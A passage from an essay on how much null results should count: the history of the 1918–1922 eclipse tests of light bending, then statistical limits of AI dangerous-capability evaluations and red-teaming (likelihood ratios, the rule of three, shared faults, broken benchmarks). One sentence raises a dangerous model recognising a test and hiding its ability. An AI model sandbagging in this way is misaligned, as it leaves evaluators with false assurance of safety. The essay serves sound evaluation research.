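The Sun's gravity shifts the apparent positions of stars directly away from the Sun, so the east–west and north–south measurements should give the same answer. The east–west values are close to the full deflection, but the north–south values are below the half deflection. Curtis gave the north–south values more weight, and all eight values from 1900 were north–south. His weighted average of the twelve values was 0.74 arcseconds, with an error of 0.03. He wrote that the mean suggested the half deflection, but that the plates disagreed too much to permit a decision for or against it.

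A bad measurement misleads more than none when a fault pushes it in one direction and the stated uncertainty leaves that fault out. The error of 0.03 was presumably a "probable error", the usual measure at the time, which half of all random errors stay below and which is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. By the formula in the previous section, a result of 0.74 with so small an error would favour the half deflection over the full one by odds with more than a hundred digits. The twelve values scatter too widely to justify such odds. Their spread implies a probable error of about 0.11 for the plain average, five times what Curtis gave for it. But even with this larger error, the result would favour the wrong prediction by more than a billion to one if the mistakes were purely random.

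Campbell found the likely fault in May 1921, after he had fitted an electric lamp behind the plates to see the stars better and saw that their images were double. Every camera at Goldendale had produced the same shape, a main image with a tail and a fainter image beside it, and Campbell concluded that the cameras had moved. Curtis blamed the wooden mounting and tubes, which could "give" a little as the instrument turned to follow the sky. He thought they had certainly moved north–south and probably a little east–west.

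That fits the table, where the north–south values look wrong. Averaging only the other two gives 1.65 arcseconds, close to the full deflection, but we'd be choosing them because we know the answer. Curtis suspected some movement in the direction of those two values as well, and two values from blurred, doubled stars are a poor basis for a conclusion. Astronomers also had no star field with a known deflection on which to test the cameras. AI evaluators can sometimes arrange this kind of positive control.

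Campbell wrote early that May that he was within ten days of finishing the re-measurement, but he never published it or sent Curtis the result. Instead, in July 1922 he complained that Curtis's sheets contained so many computational errors that they must have averaged out. Curtis replied, "It impresses me as not quite fair," and said he had put enough work into the problem to earn the right to know how it came out.

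Each man had a point. Campbell was right about the plates, and he was generally slow to publish anything that might contain a mistake. Curtis was a convinced opponent of relativity and expected Lick's negative results to look better "when the Einstein theory goes into the discard", which he thought would happen within ten years. Yet his draft described the plates, listed the values that disagreed, and called the result indecisive. Publishing it would have corrected what Campbell had said in London.

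Earman and Glymour think the 1918 results had almost no effect on how scientists received general relativity, because Lick never published them. But the geophysicist Louis Bauer quoted the preliminary result in a series of articles in 1920, according to *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020). His readers could learn that Lick had a result, but not that Campbell was losing confidence in it.

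### Three telescopes in 1919

The British expeditions used three telescopes. Each party had an astrograph, a type of telescope built for photographing wide areas of the sky, and the Sobral party also took a smaller telescope with a 4-inch lens as a reserve. These are the results that Dyson and colleagues published:

| Telescope | Plates used | Stars on each | Deflection at the Sun's edge | Probable error |
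|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 7 | 7 | 1.98″ | 0.12″ |
| Principe astrograph | 2 | 5 | 1.61″ | 0.30″ |
| Sobral astrograph | 16 | 6 to 12 | 0.93″ | none given |

The 4-inch plates passed the check that Goldendale failed. They gave 1.94 arcseconds measured north–south and 2.06 measured east–west. The stars looked alike on the eclipse and comparison plates, and their shifts shrank with distance from the Sun roughly as expected if gravity caused them. The result is high by only about 1.3 standard deviations.

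At Principe, Eddington compared each of his two usable plates with two plates from Oxford and got deflections of 1.94, 1.44, 1.55 and 1.67 arcseconds. To calculate how far one plate was rotated relative to the other, he had to assume a value for the deflection, which could have biased the result towards the theory he favoured. He assumed three-quarters of the full deflection, halfway between the two predictions, and made a small correction afterwards. He measured a third plate, which gave 2.90 arcseconds with a probable error of 0.87, and left it out as practically worthless.

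The problem came from the Sobral astrograph, whose focus had changed during the eclipse. Accounts give different figures for its result. Most of these figures come from the 1920 report, and they differ because the astronomers analysed the same plates in several ways.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 0.86″ | The average over all 16 plates, using every measured star |
| 0.93″ | Five bright stars, with the average change of scale from all the plates; the figure in the report's conclusions |
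| 0.99″ | The same five stars, with scale and deflection fitted afresh for each plate |
| 1.52″ | The same five stars, assuming that only the air and the Earth's motion had changed the scale |
| 0.97″ and 1.40″ | Dyson's talk in London on 6 November 1919 |

Earman and Glymour quote the talk, in which Dyson said that 1.40 came from taking the scale from check plates. Neither of his figures is in the 1920 report, which says that the party took a few check plates at Sobral but did not use them. He may have been giving provisional values. The figures to go by are 0.93 and 1.52, and the report's own equation shows why they are so far apart. For the five bright stars, the average over the plates came to

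α + 0.240e = 0.0435

where α is again the deflection and e the change of scale, both in turns of the micrometer screw. The equation has two unknowns, so α depends on what one believes about e. The plates themselves suggested that e was 0.082. That makes α about 0.024, which corresponds to 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. The known effects of the air and the Earth's motion account for an e of only 0.020. With that value α is 0.039, or 1.52 arcseconds.

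The astrograph's result was close to the half deflection if the Sun's heat had changed the scale of the photographs, but closer to the full deflection if the heat had only blurred the stars. The observers could not tell which had happened, so they gave the astrograph little weight and based their conclusion on the other two telescopes, mainly the 4-inch.

### Were they right to set the plates aside?

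For sixty years few people objected. Campbell did remark in 1923 that Eddington had given considerable weight to the Principe plates and almost none to those from the Sobral astrograph, although the Principe images were worse. "The logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear," he wrote. Earman and Glymour broadened this complaint in 1980. The Sobral astrograph had many more plates and stars than Principe, and by their calculation its results varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 0.48 arcseconds against 0.44. They found it hard to see decisive grounds for dismissing one set and not the other. They thought the best estimate from all three telescopes would lie between the half deflection and the full one.

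They also had doubts about Eddington himself. He had been sure of general relativity before he sailed, and he hoped a British test of a German theory would help reconcile the two countries' scientists. His later books gave the results from Principe and the 4-inch lens but never mentioned the Sobral astrograph.

Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, answers that Eddington did not make the decision. The Sobral plates went to Greenwich, where Dyson supervised the measuring. The surviving worksheets have Dyson's handwriting throughout and none of Eddington's. On 3 October 1919 Eddington wrote to Dyson that he was glad to hear the 4-inch plates had given the full deflection, because he had been worrying over his own plates and could not reconcile them with the half deflection. So Dyson's team had told him about the low astrograph result first, and he had responded by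 re-examining his own work. Dyson was fairly sceptical of relativity and wrote to a colleague the next year that the result was "contrary to my expectations".

This clears Eddington of choosing the plates, but it doesn't show that the choice was sound. A sceptic can also throw out good data, for instance when a better-looking instrument gives a different result. Stronger evidence comes from a note the observers made at three in the morning on 30 May 1919, the night after the eclipse. They had just developed four of the astrograph's plates, found the focus badly changed, and wrote, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." Nobody had measured any stars yet, so nobody knew which prediction the plates would support. Dyson mentioned the problem to the Royal Astronomical Society on 13 June, months before Greenwich had a result.

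Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody point out that Earman and Glymour's figure of 0.48 arcseconds for the Sobral astrograph is only the spread of the individual results around their average. The matching figure for Principe is 0.22. The 0.44 for Principe also includes an allowance for errors that affect every plate alike, and nobody could estimate that allowance for the Sobral astrograph.

If we left out the allowance and treated the astrograph's errors as purely random, averaging its 18 results (two of the 16 plates were measured twice) would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.11 arcseconds. The astrograph would then appear to be the most precise of the three telescopes, and its result of 0.93 would lie seven standard deviations below the full deflection. The extra plates that Earman and Glymour count in its favour would make a wrong answer look very secure.

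Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody fitted the published measurements again and found a scatter of 0.90 arcseconds for the astrograph. They then combined the three telescopes, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

| Telescopes included | Combined deflection | Standard deviations above the half deflection |
|---|---|---|
| 4-inch and Principe | 1.93″ | 6.2 |
| All three | 1.90″ | 6.4 |
| All three, with Earman and Glymour's 0.48″ for the astrograph | 1.82″ | 5.9 |

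On these figures, the disputed decision to exclude the plates made almost no difference, and including them moves the average closer to Einstein's value. Earman and Glymour's guess is right only if the telescopes are given about equal weight, and the average is then 1.51 arcseconds, still closer to the full deflection than to half of it. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody call their combined results indicative because the calculations treat every error as random. All of these results depend heavily on the 4-inch lens, so a hidden fault in that telescope would have made them all unreliable.

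Campbell's complaint about Principe is harder to dismiss. The British report's first reply is that the fault at Sobral was unlikely to have occurred at Principe, because the temperature was steady and cloud kept the Sun off the mirror. Its second is that taking the scale from the check plates raised the gap between the two predictions, for the most useful stars, from about 0.3 to 0.6 arcseconds, which is easier to measure on poor images.

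These are good reasons, but Eddington adopted the method only after cloud had spoiled his original plan, and he admitted that he had earlier thought it too risky. Principe is best seen as weak support, since it relied on only two plates, he chose the method late, and the result is only 1.7 standard deviations from the half deflection. Dyson would have had much the same case without it.

The report did let readers judge for themselves. It printed the low result, the alternative of 1.52, the focus note and enough measurements for others to repeat much of the work. That let Earman and Glymour attack the decision and Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody defend it. But someone who read only Eddington's books would not have known there was a third telescope.

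### The same plates again, and another eclipse

In 1979 the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates with a modern machine and software. Kennefick gives the results as 1.90 ± 0.11 arcseconds for the 4-inch lens and 1.55 ± 0.34 for the astrograph. The astrograph result almost matches the 1.52 that Dyson's team had obtained by assuming no unexpected change of scale.

Kennefick grants that this could be coincidence, but he takes it as support for the view that the methods of 1919 could not properly separate the change of scale from the deflection on these plates. That seems right, but the new figure is not strong evidence about gravity. Taken alone, and with its errors treated as random, it favours the full deflection over the half by about 6 to 1. It also can't justify what Dyson did, which has to be judged on what he knew in 1919, because it came sixty years later.

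New measurements of old plates could not expose a fault that had affected the plates themselves, so astronomers needed another eclipse. The next suitable one crossed Australia on 21 September 1922. According to Will, seven teams tried to measure the deflection and three succeeded. Dyson's colleagues had prepared to use check plates to find the scale independently, but bad weather stopped them. The Lick team had clear skies, and Campbell and his colleague Robert Trumpler obtained 1.72 arcseconds, with an error of 0.11. Even if that is a probable error, the result is more than five standard deviations above the half deflection. A Canadian team and an English–Australian team obtained much less precise values, between 1.2 and 2.3 arcseconds.

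The Lick result was a proper retest of the British one because the stars, telescopes and observers were all different. A warm mirror at Sobral could not have influenced it. It also came from Campbell, who had publicly ruled out the full deflection in 1919. Earman and Glymour think the years spent on the Goldendale plates taught his staff how to do the work.

According to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, Dyson only then accepted that no unrecognised fault had spoiled the 1919 measurements. Curtis conceded in a letter to a Canadian astronomer that "there may be a deflection," but he was still not ready to accept Einstein's theory and called himself a heretic.

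### When may a result be thrown out?

Scientists have to discard some results, or a warped mirror would count as much as a good one. They may discard a result when they can show a fault without relying on whether they liked the answer. The Sobral astrograph's results meet this condition because the observers recorded the bad focus before they had an answer. They also knew one way the bad focus could have changed the result, and their two figures show by how much.

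Goldendale meets this standard less clearly. Campbell had known the result for almost two years when he noticed the double stars, and by then the British had announced the opposite result. He might not have looked so hard if Curtis had found 0.15. But anyone who looked at the plates could see that the stars were double, whatever they thought of Einstein, and the measurements in the two directions disagreed whichever prediction was right. A fault found late can still be a sound reason to drop a result. The risk is that people look for faults only in results they dislike, so Campbell was right to ask whether Principe had received the same scrutiny as Sobral.

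The red-shift of sunlight shows what happens without such a rule. Before 1919, only a few spectral lines had shown the shift that Einstein predicted. Within a year of the eclipse announcement, several researchers reported finding it. Earman and Glymour argue that the measurements had not improved, but that astronomers now believed the theory, partly because of the eclipse, and so were willing to throw out the lines that did not fit.

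Those astronomers were right that the shift exists. But moving gas and pressure in the Sun's atmosphere also displace the lines, as Will explains, and nobody measured the shift in sunlight reliably until 1962. In 1920, the main reason to prefer the lines that matched Einstein's prediction was the match itself.

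## How much should a null result change what we believe?

The astronomers who kept the spectral lines that agreed with Einstein and threw out the others used the conclusion to decide how much each measurement counted. Under Bayes' rule, one instead first asks how probable the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. These two probabilities determine how much the result should change anyone's opinion.

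The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

For a search that finds nothing, write s for the test's sensitivity and f for its false alarm rate, the probability that it reports a dangerous ability in a model that has none. A dangerous model gets a null result with probability 1 − s and a safe one with probability 1 − f, so

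likelihood ratio in favour of safety = (1 − f) / (1 − s)

If a test has a sensitivity (s) of 90% and a false alarm rate (f) of zero, the ratio is 10, meaning a null result is ten times as likely when the effect is absent as when it is present. When s and f are equal, the ratio is 1 and a null result should not change anyone's opinion. This was the case in Brazil, where rain reduced both s and f to zero.

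A test can also have a likelihood ratio of 1 when nothing interrupts it, if it is too small. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation they reported had called for 1,800. If one treatment had been better by the amount they thought worthwhile, the trial had only a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. By the usual convention, it had the same chance if the treatments were equally good. A null result was therefore about 95% likely in both cases. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

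The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (Sober, 2009) examines it using the example of fossils that nobody has found. The probability we assign to a claim before a search must equal the average of the probabilities we might assign afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if finding a fossil of an intermediate species would raise the probability that two species share an ancestor, failing to find one must lower it, at least slightly.

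How much a failed search should lower our belief depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose that an intermediate species, if it existed, had one chance in 1,000 of leaving a fossil that someone has since found. Finding the fossil would settle the matter, but not finding it gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.001 against common ancestry. For searches this weak, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is close enough to true to be good advice.

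Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that geologists who study the distant past do argue from missing evidence, even though they seldom had much chance of finding any. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions, such as whether the evidence would have survived. That is a good reason to do more research, but it doesn't make the argument from missing evidence any stronger, and someone deciding now whether to release an AI model needs to know how strong that argument is.

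### Surviving without a test

A claim can last for years because nobody has managed to test it, as the half deflection did from 1911 to 1915. The philosopher Karl Popper was a student when the British announced their eclipse results, and the risk Einstein had taken impressed him. Popper (1957) wrote in *Science* that confirming evidence should count only when it comes from a genuine test, "a serious but unsuccessful attempt to falsify the theory". The half deflection met his standard for a scientific claim because a measurement could have refuted it, but it had no support of the kind he wanted because every attempt to measure it had failed.

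Whether a test is serious also depends on what the rival explanation predicts. Popper wrote that everybody before Einstein would have expected the stars to stay in place, then admitted in a footnote that classical physics can account for about half of the shift. Someone who already expected that half would have seen little risk in testing whether light bends at all.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo developed Popper's idea into a severity requirement (Mayo 2025, *Severe Testing*). Under this requirement, data support a claim only if they fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the severity of a null result is the probability that the test would have found the ability if the model had it. A null result from a working test with 90% sensitivity therefore has a severity of 0.9.

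In this simple case, severity and the likelihood ratio carry the same information. With no false alarms, the ratio in favour of safety is 1 / (1 − severity), so a severity of 0.9 gives a ratio of 10 and a severity of zero gives a ratio of 1. But severity is not the probability that the claim is true, which can be high even if the claim is untested. For example, we can be nearly certain, without testing it, that a spam filter cannot plan a cyberattack.

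Mayo has two objections to relying on likelihood ratios alone. The first is that they compare one hypothesis with another, and both may be wrong. A single white swan overwhelmingly favors "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it is almost no evidence that the figure is 90%. Curtis's average gave enormous odds for the half deflection, but those odds had the same weakness, because neither hypothesis allowed for cameras that had moved.

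The second objection concerns selection. Suppose evaluators try five versions of a test, each with an independent 90% chance of exposing a dangerous model, and publish only one that found no danger. Mayo argues that the likelihood ratio of the published data stays the same, although the procedure has become much worse at detecting danger. A Bayesian can answer that the evidence is "at least one of five versions found no danger". A dangerous model would produce that outcome 41% of the time, so the ratio in favour of safety falls from 10 to 2.4. The answer is sound, but readers can make this correction only if the evaluators disclose the other four versions.

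### When nobody can see that the search failed

Perrine's failed eclipse test in 1912 gave him no photographs of the stars, so nobody could have mistaken it for a measurement of no deflection. That measurement would have required photographs showing the stars in their usual places.

A search for danger in an AI model often lacks this safeguard. Evaluators count how many times the model did the dangerous thing. A safe model produces a count of zero, but so does a crashed tool, a wrong answer key or a model that refuses to try. These failures look like evidence of safety, and zeros give evaluators nothing unusual to investigate, whereas a surprising success at least leaves a transcript to read.

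*Limitations*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft until researchers gave it suitable scaffolding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests are generally still not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Evaluators should therefore allow for some chance that a null result came from a test that could not have found anything.

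An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Before the test, the evaluators give a 20% probability that a model has a dangerous ability. A working test finds the ability 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A void run always returns zero. If there is a 30% chance that the whole run was void, a dangerous model gets a null result with probability

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37

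because either the run was void, or it worked and missed. A safe model always gets a null result. The odds of danger fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.0925, which is a probability of 8.5%.

| State of the run | Chance that a dangerous model gets a null result | Likelihood ratio in favour of safety | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly worked | 10% | 10 | 2.4% |
| 30% chance that it was void | 37% | 2.7 | 8.5% |
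| Certainly void | 100% | 1 | 20% |

The 8.5% is a weighted average of the other two probabilities. A null result is slight evidence of a fault, because a void run always produces one and a working run sometimes doesn't. After seeing it, the evaluators should raise the chance of a void run from 30% to 34%. Weighting the 20% for a void run by 0.34 and the 2.4% for a working run by 0.66 gives 8.5%.

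An evaluator who ignores the possible fault would report 2.4%, understating the danger by a factor of three and a half. The test is still informative, since it lowers the estimate from 20% to 8.5%. The starting figure of 20% is a judgment, and someone who started at 50% would end at 27%. People who disagree about the starting figure can still agree on the ratio of 2.7, which depends only on the test, and divide their own starting odds by it.

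### Why repetition stops helping

The obvious remedy for a doubtful test is to run it again, and this has worked well in medicine. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five showed a statistically significant benefit, and doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value. Pooling the trials showed that it cut deaths by 22%. Most of the trials were too small to detect the benefit reliably, and combining them averaged out much of the random error.

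A fault that every run shares does not cancel. Let w be the probability that one such fault has voided all the runs. If the runs are otherwise independent, a dangerous model gets n null results in a row with probability

w + (1 − w)(1 − s)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n, so the probability can never fall below w. A safe model gets n null results with a probability of at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety can't exceed 1/w, however many times the evaluators repeat the test.

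With a 30% chance of a shared fault, the limit is 3.3. For the same example, the table compares one shared fault with faults that occur separately, with a 30% chance in each run.

| Null results in a row | Probability of danger, shared fault | Probability of danger, separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 7.0% | practically zero |

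If the runs share a fault, the second run lowers the probability by little more than a percentage point, and runs after the third do not lower it further. Lowering the probability from 20% to 1% would take a likelihood ratio of about 25, which is possible only if the chance of a shared fault is below about 4%.

Checking the set-up would help more than repeating the test. If a check cuts the chance of a void run from 30% to 5%, a single null result lowers the probability of danger to 3.5%, half the lowest figure that any number of unchecked repeats could reach. A different test, built by other people with other tools, would also help, because it is less likely to share the fault. The Lick astronomers' 1922 photographs from Australia provided such a test of the British result.

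The limit depends on how likely a void run is *if the model is dangerous*. In the example, a void run is equally likely for safe and dangerous models, but it would be more likely for a dangerous model that recognised the test and hid its ability.

### What a count of zero rules out

So far the test has had a single outcome, found or not found. Many AI evaluations instead send a model hundreds of requests and count the harmful responses. If each response has the same probability p of being harmful, and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing none in n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that a clean sheet leaves reasonably open:

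p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it comes from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. Surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications, and Eypasch and colleagues warned that a complication missing from a series can still happen to a later patient.

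For the model that completed none of 50 hacking tasks, the rule gives an upper limit of 6%, so the model might still succeed in up to about one of every 17 attempts at similar tasks.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run of that length would turn up at least one case at least 95% of the time. Saying that the rate is *probably* below the limit also requires a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against trying to avoid this issue with a supposedly neutral prior, because different neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice. After 520 clean responses, a prior that treats all rates as equally probable gives an expected rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.10%.

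According to the same article, using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire when people reuse the number in later decisions. The limit depends only on how many trials the evaluators ran. A developer who ranked ten dangers by their upper limits would put the least tested one first, even if there were good reasons to think it harmless.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size. It is the test's sensitivity to an effect of that size, so the same test has different power for effects of different sizes. If evaluators count even one harmful response as a detection, 520 requests have a 99.5% chance of detecting a model with a harm rate of 1%, but only a 41% chance of detecting one with a rate of 0.1%. Low power was common in medicine. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials without a significant result, which found that only 30% were large enough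 to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

### Common harms and rare ones

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies these formulas to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. AdvBench, one of the best-known public test sets, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to them, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, but it would give about 1,000 harmful responses to a million requests of the same kind.

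Kaur argues that a null result can be strong evidence when the harm is common, so critics go too far when they call such tests nearly worthless. To measure the strength of that evidence, Kaur compares a model with an elevated harm rate to one with half that rate. The likelihood ratios below follow from Kaur's formula.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio in favour of half that rate | Prompts needed for a ratio of 10 |
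|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

Each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, the evaluators need ten times as many prompts. Kaur states the consequence as two theorems. Suppose that evaluators can afford at most N independent trials, that they want a likelihood ratio of at least K, and that the acceptable rate is r times the elevated one. The boundary is then at a harm rate of about

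ln K / [N(1 − r)]

A test of feasible length that finds no harmful responses gives the required evidence if the rate is above this boundary, but not if it is below, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 trials, a required ratio of 2 and r equal to one half, the boundary is about one harmful response in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons, for example, is rarer than this, because nobody has measured those rates well. For any category that is rarer, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the test and look for other kinds of evidence.

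Setting r to one half affects the numbers but not the pattern. If the acceptable model never produces the harm, evaluators need about half as many prompts, but at a rate of 0.1%, 520 prompts with no harmful response still give a ratio of only 1.7. How evaluators score responses matters more. A stricter scorer that also counts borderline answers raises the measured rate and may move a category above the boundary, but it also measures a broader kind of harm.

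Kaur finds that, for an elevated rate of 1%, seeing no harmful responses in 520 is 1.4 times as strong evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as seeing exactly one. Both results favour the acceptable rate, so this comparison does not show good news outweighing bad. We would expect about five harmful responses at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate, so a single one fits the acceptable rate better. Kaur's paper explains this, but its abstract leaves it out. The two results point in opposite directions, with seeing none the stronger evidence, only for elevated rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

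A harmful response that evaluators can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of the harm. If the harm is rare, a test that finds no harmful responses provides little evidence that the model is incapable of it.

A smaller number of better attacks can be worth more than a long list of prompts. Kaur replaces the harm rate with two elicitation rates: q₁, the probability that the procedure draws out the harm from a dangerous model, and q₀, the same probability for an acceptable one. These take the places of s and f in the formula for a single test, and over n independent attempts

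likelihood ratio in favour of safety = [(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]ⁿ

Kaur's numbers here are illustrative. If a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 9. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to reach the same ratio at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 1.5, and five in a row give only 7.6. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failures provide no evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Developers often publish only the success rate of their attacks, which is not enough to distinguish these three cases.

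To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control. Kaur writes that developers routinely build models that could serve as one but rarely report how often their procedure succeeds against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

Kaur also distinguishes putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate from showing that it is safer than another model. A set of 520 prompts is large enough to show that a harm rate is below 1%, but it gives only a 23% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

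### Putting the burden of proof on safety

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the usual statistical test. They set a threshold rate p₀ and ask when the results justify concluding that the model's true success rate is below it. A medical trial starts by assuming that a drug does nothing and looks for evidence against that assumption. Starting an evaluation by assuming that a model lacks a dangerous capability would let a small, poor test count as reassurance.

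If the model never succeeds, the rule of three applies, and ruling out a success rate of 1% or more with a 5% risk of error takes 299 trials. By the ordinary binomial formula, the requirement rises to 473 trials if the model succeeds once and 628 if it succeeds twice. A single lucky success therefore need not end the evaluation, provided that the evaluators fixed the rule in advance.

A model can be safe and still fail to meet the standard. If its true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, it will produce no successes in 299 trials about 74% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate such power curves and also describe a sequential test, in which evaluators update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop once it passes a preset limit. When the capability is truly absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees.

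They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, ten independent tests with a 5% risk of error would have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the ten tests, so each needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. Developers usually report on each capability separately, but one who claims only that *all* ten are absent doesn't need the correction. That claim would be wrong only if a test had missed a capability that was present, and each test already limits that risk to 5%.

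Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations. Several widely cited ones that reported finding no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

### Counting trials that are not independent

Kaur's theorems and the tests for absence both assume independent trials, and AI evaluations often violate this assumption. Test writers commonly produce a family of many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520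 prompts are equivalent to about 150 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages in one attack, adapting each to the last reply, has carried out one trial, not a hundred. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by miscounting trials. There is a similar difficulty in Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, which listed four failures among 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. One of the four prompts produced a bad response about half the time. The report did not give the total number of bad responses, so readers could not work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

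Even if the trials are independent, the limit of 0.57% applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. But the real requests came mostly from ordinary users, and the test sets may be closer to what attackers send.

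A shared fault is the extreme case of dependence, because it makes every response clean at once. In Kaur's strongest example, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful responses is 13.7 times as likely if the model's harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. If there is a 10% chance that a fault voided the run, that ratio drops to 1.6. Adding prompts lowers it further. Even the safer model should give about ten harmful responses to 2,100 prompts, so if these are the only two possible harm rates, a run with none almost certainly means that the run was void, and the ratio is practically 1.

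## How can the set-up of an evaluation hide a dangerous ability?

The earlier formula included the probability that a fault voids a whole run. In real evaluations, that fault may be a website that changes its layout, an attempt that reaches its spending limit, or a model that declines to try. The scoring program records each of these as a failure. Repeating the test corrects some of these faults but not others.

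### Tasks that nobody could pass

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A benchmark has *task validity* if agents with the ability it tests can pass its tasks and agents without it cannot. It has *outcome validity* if passing a task means the agent did it. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. The developers of eight had not acknowledged weaknesses in the benchmarks' design or implementation.

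One of the ten, OSWorld, measures whether an agent can operate a computer. Its Chrome tasks use live websites, and the scoring program looks for particular elements in each page's code. After the benchmark came out, changes to the websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks are also 28% of the 46, so a loss that large means the agent would have passed all 13 if they had worked. The true loss may have been smaller, but more runs would not have reduced it, because the broken tasks fail every time.

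Scoring programs can also reject correct answers. Some accept an answer only if it follows a particular word, such as "Answer:", even though the model wasn't told to use it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that put the resulting underestimate at 5.3%. Grey and Segerie write that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt's format can change a model's performance, and repeating a test with a badly chosen format doesn't correct the error.

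Crashes are different, because more runs can make up for them. Suppose that evaluators run a test 100 times, see no successes, and report by the rule of three that the success rate is below about 3%. Someone then reads the logs and finds that 40 of the runs crashed before the model had finished, and that the scoring program counted them as failures. Only 60 runs tested the model, so the upper limit is

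1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

or about 5%. Forty more working runs would bring it back to 3%. But if nobody notices the crashes, a longer test doesn't remove the error. After 200 runs with the same crash rate, the evaluators would report a limit of 1.5% when the data supported only 2.5%.

Even the 5% figure holds only if the crashes were random. Long attempts have more time to crash, and hard tasks need long attempts, so the crashes may have removed mainly attempts that would have succeeded. If all 40 crashed attempts would have succeeded, the model's success rate was 40%. A study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), avoided one version of this problem by rerunning every attempt in which a single call to the model exceeded a 90-minute limit.

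### Faults that raise the score

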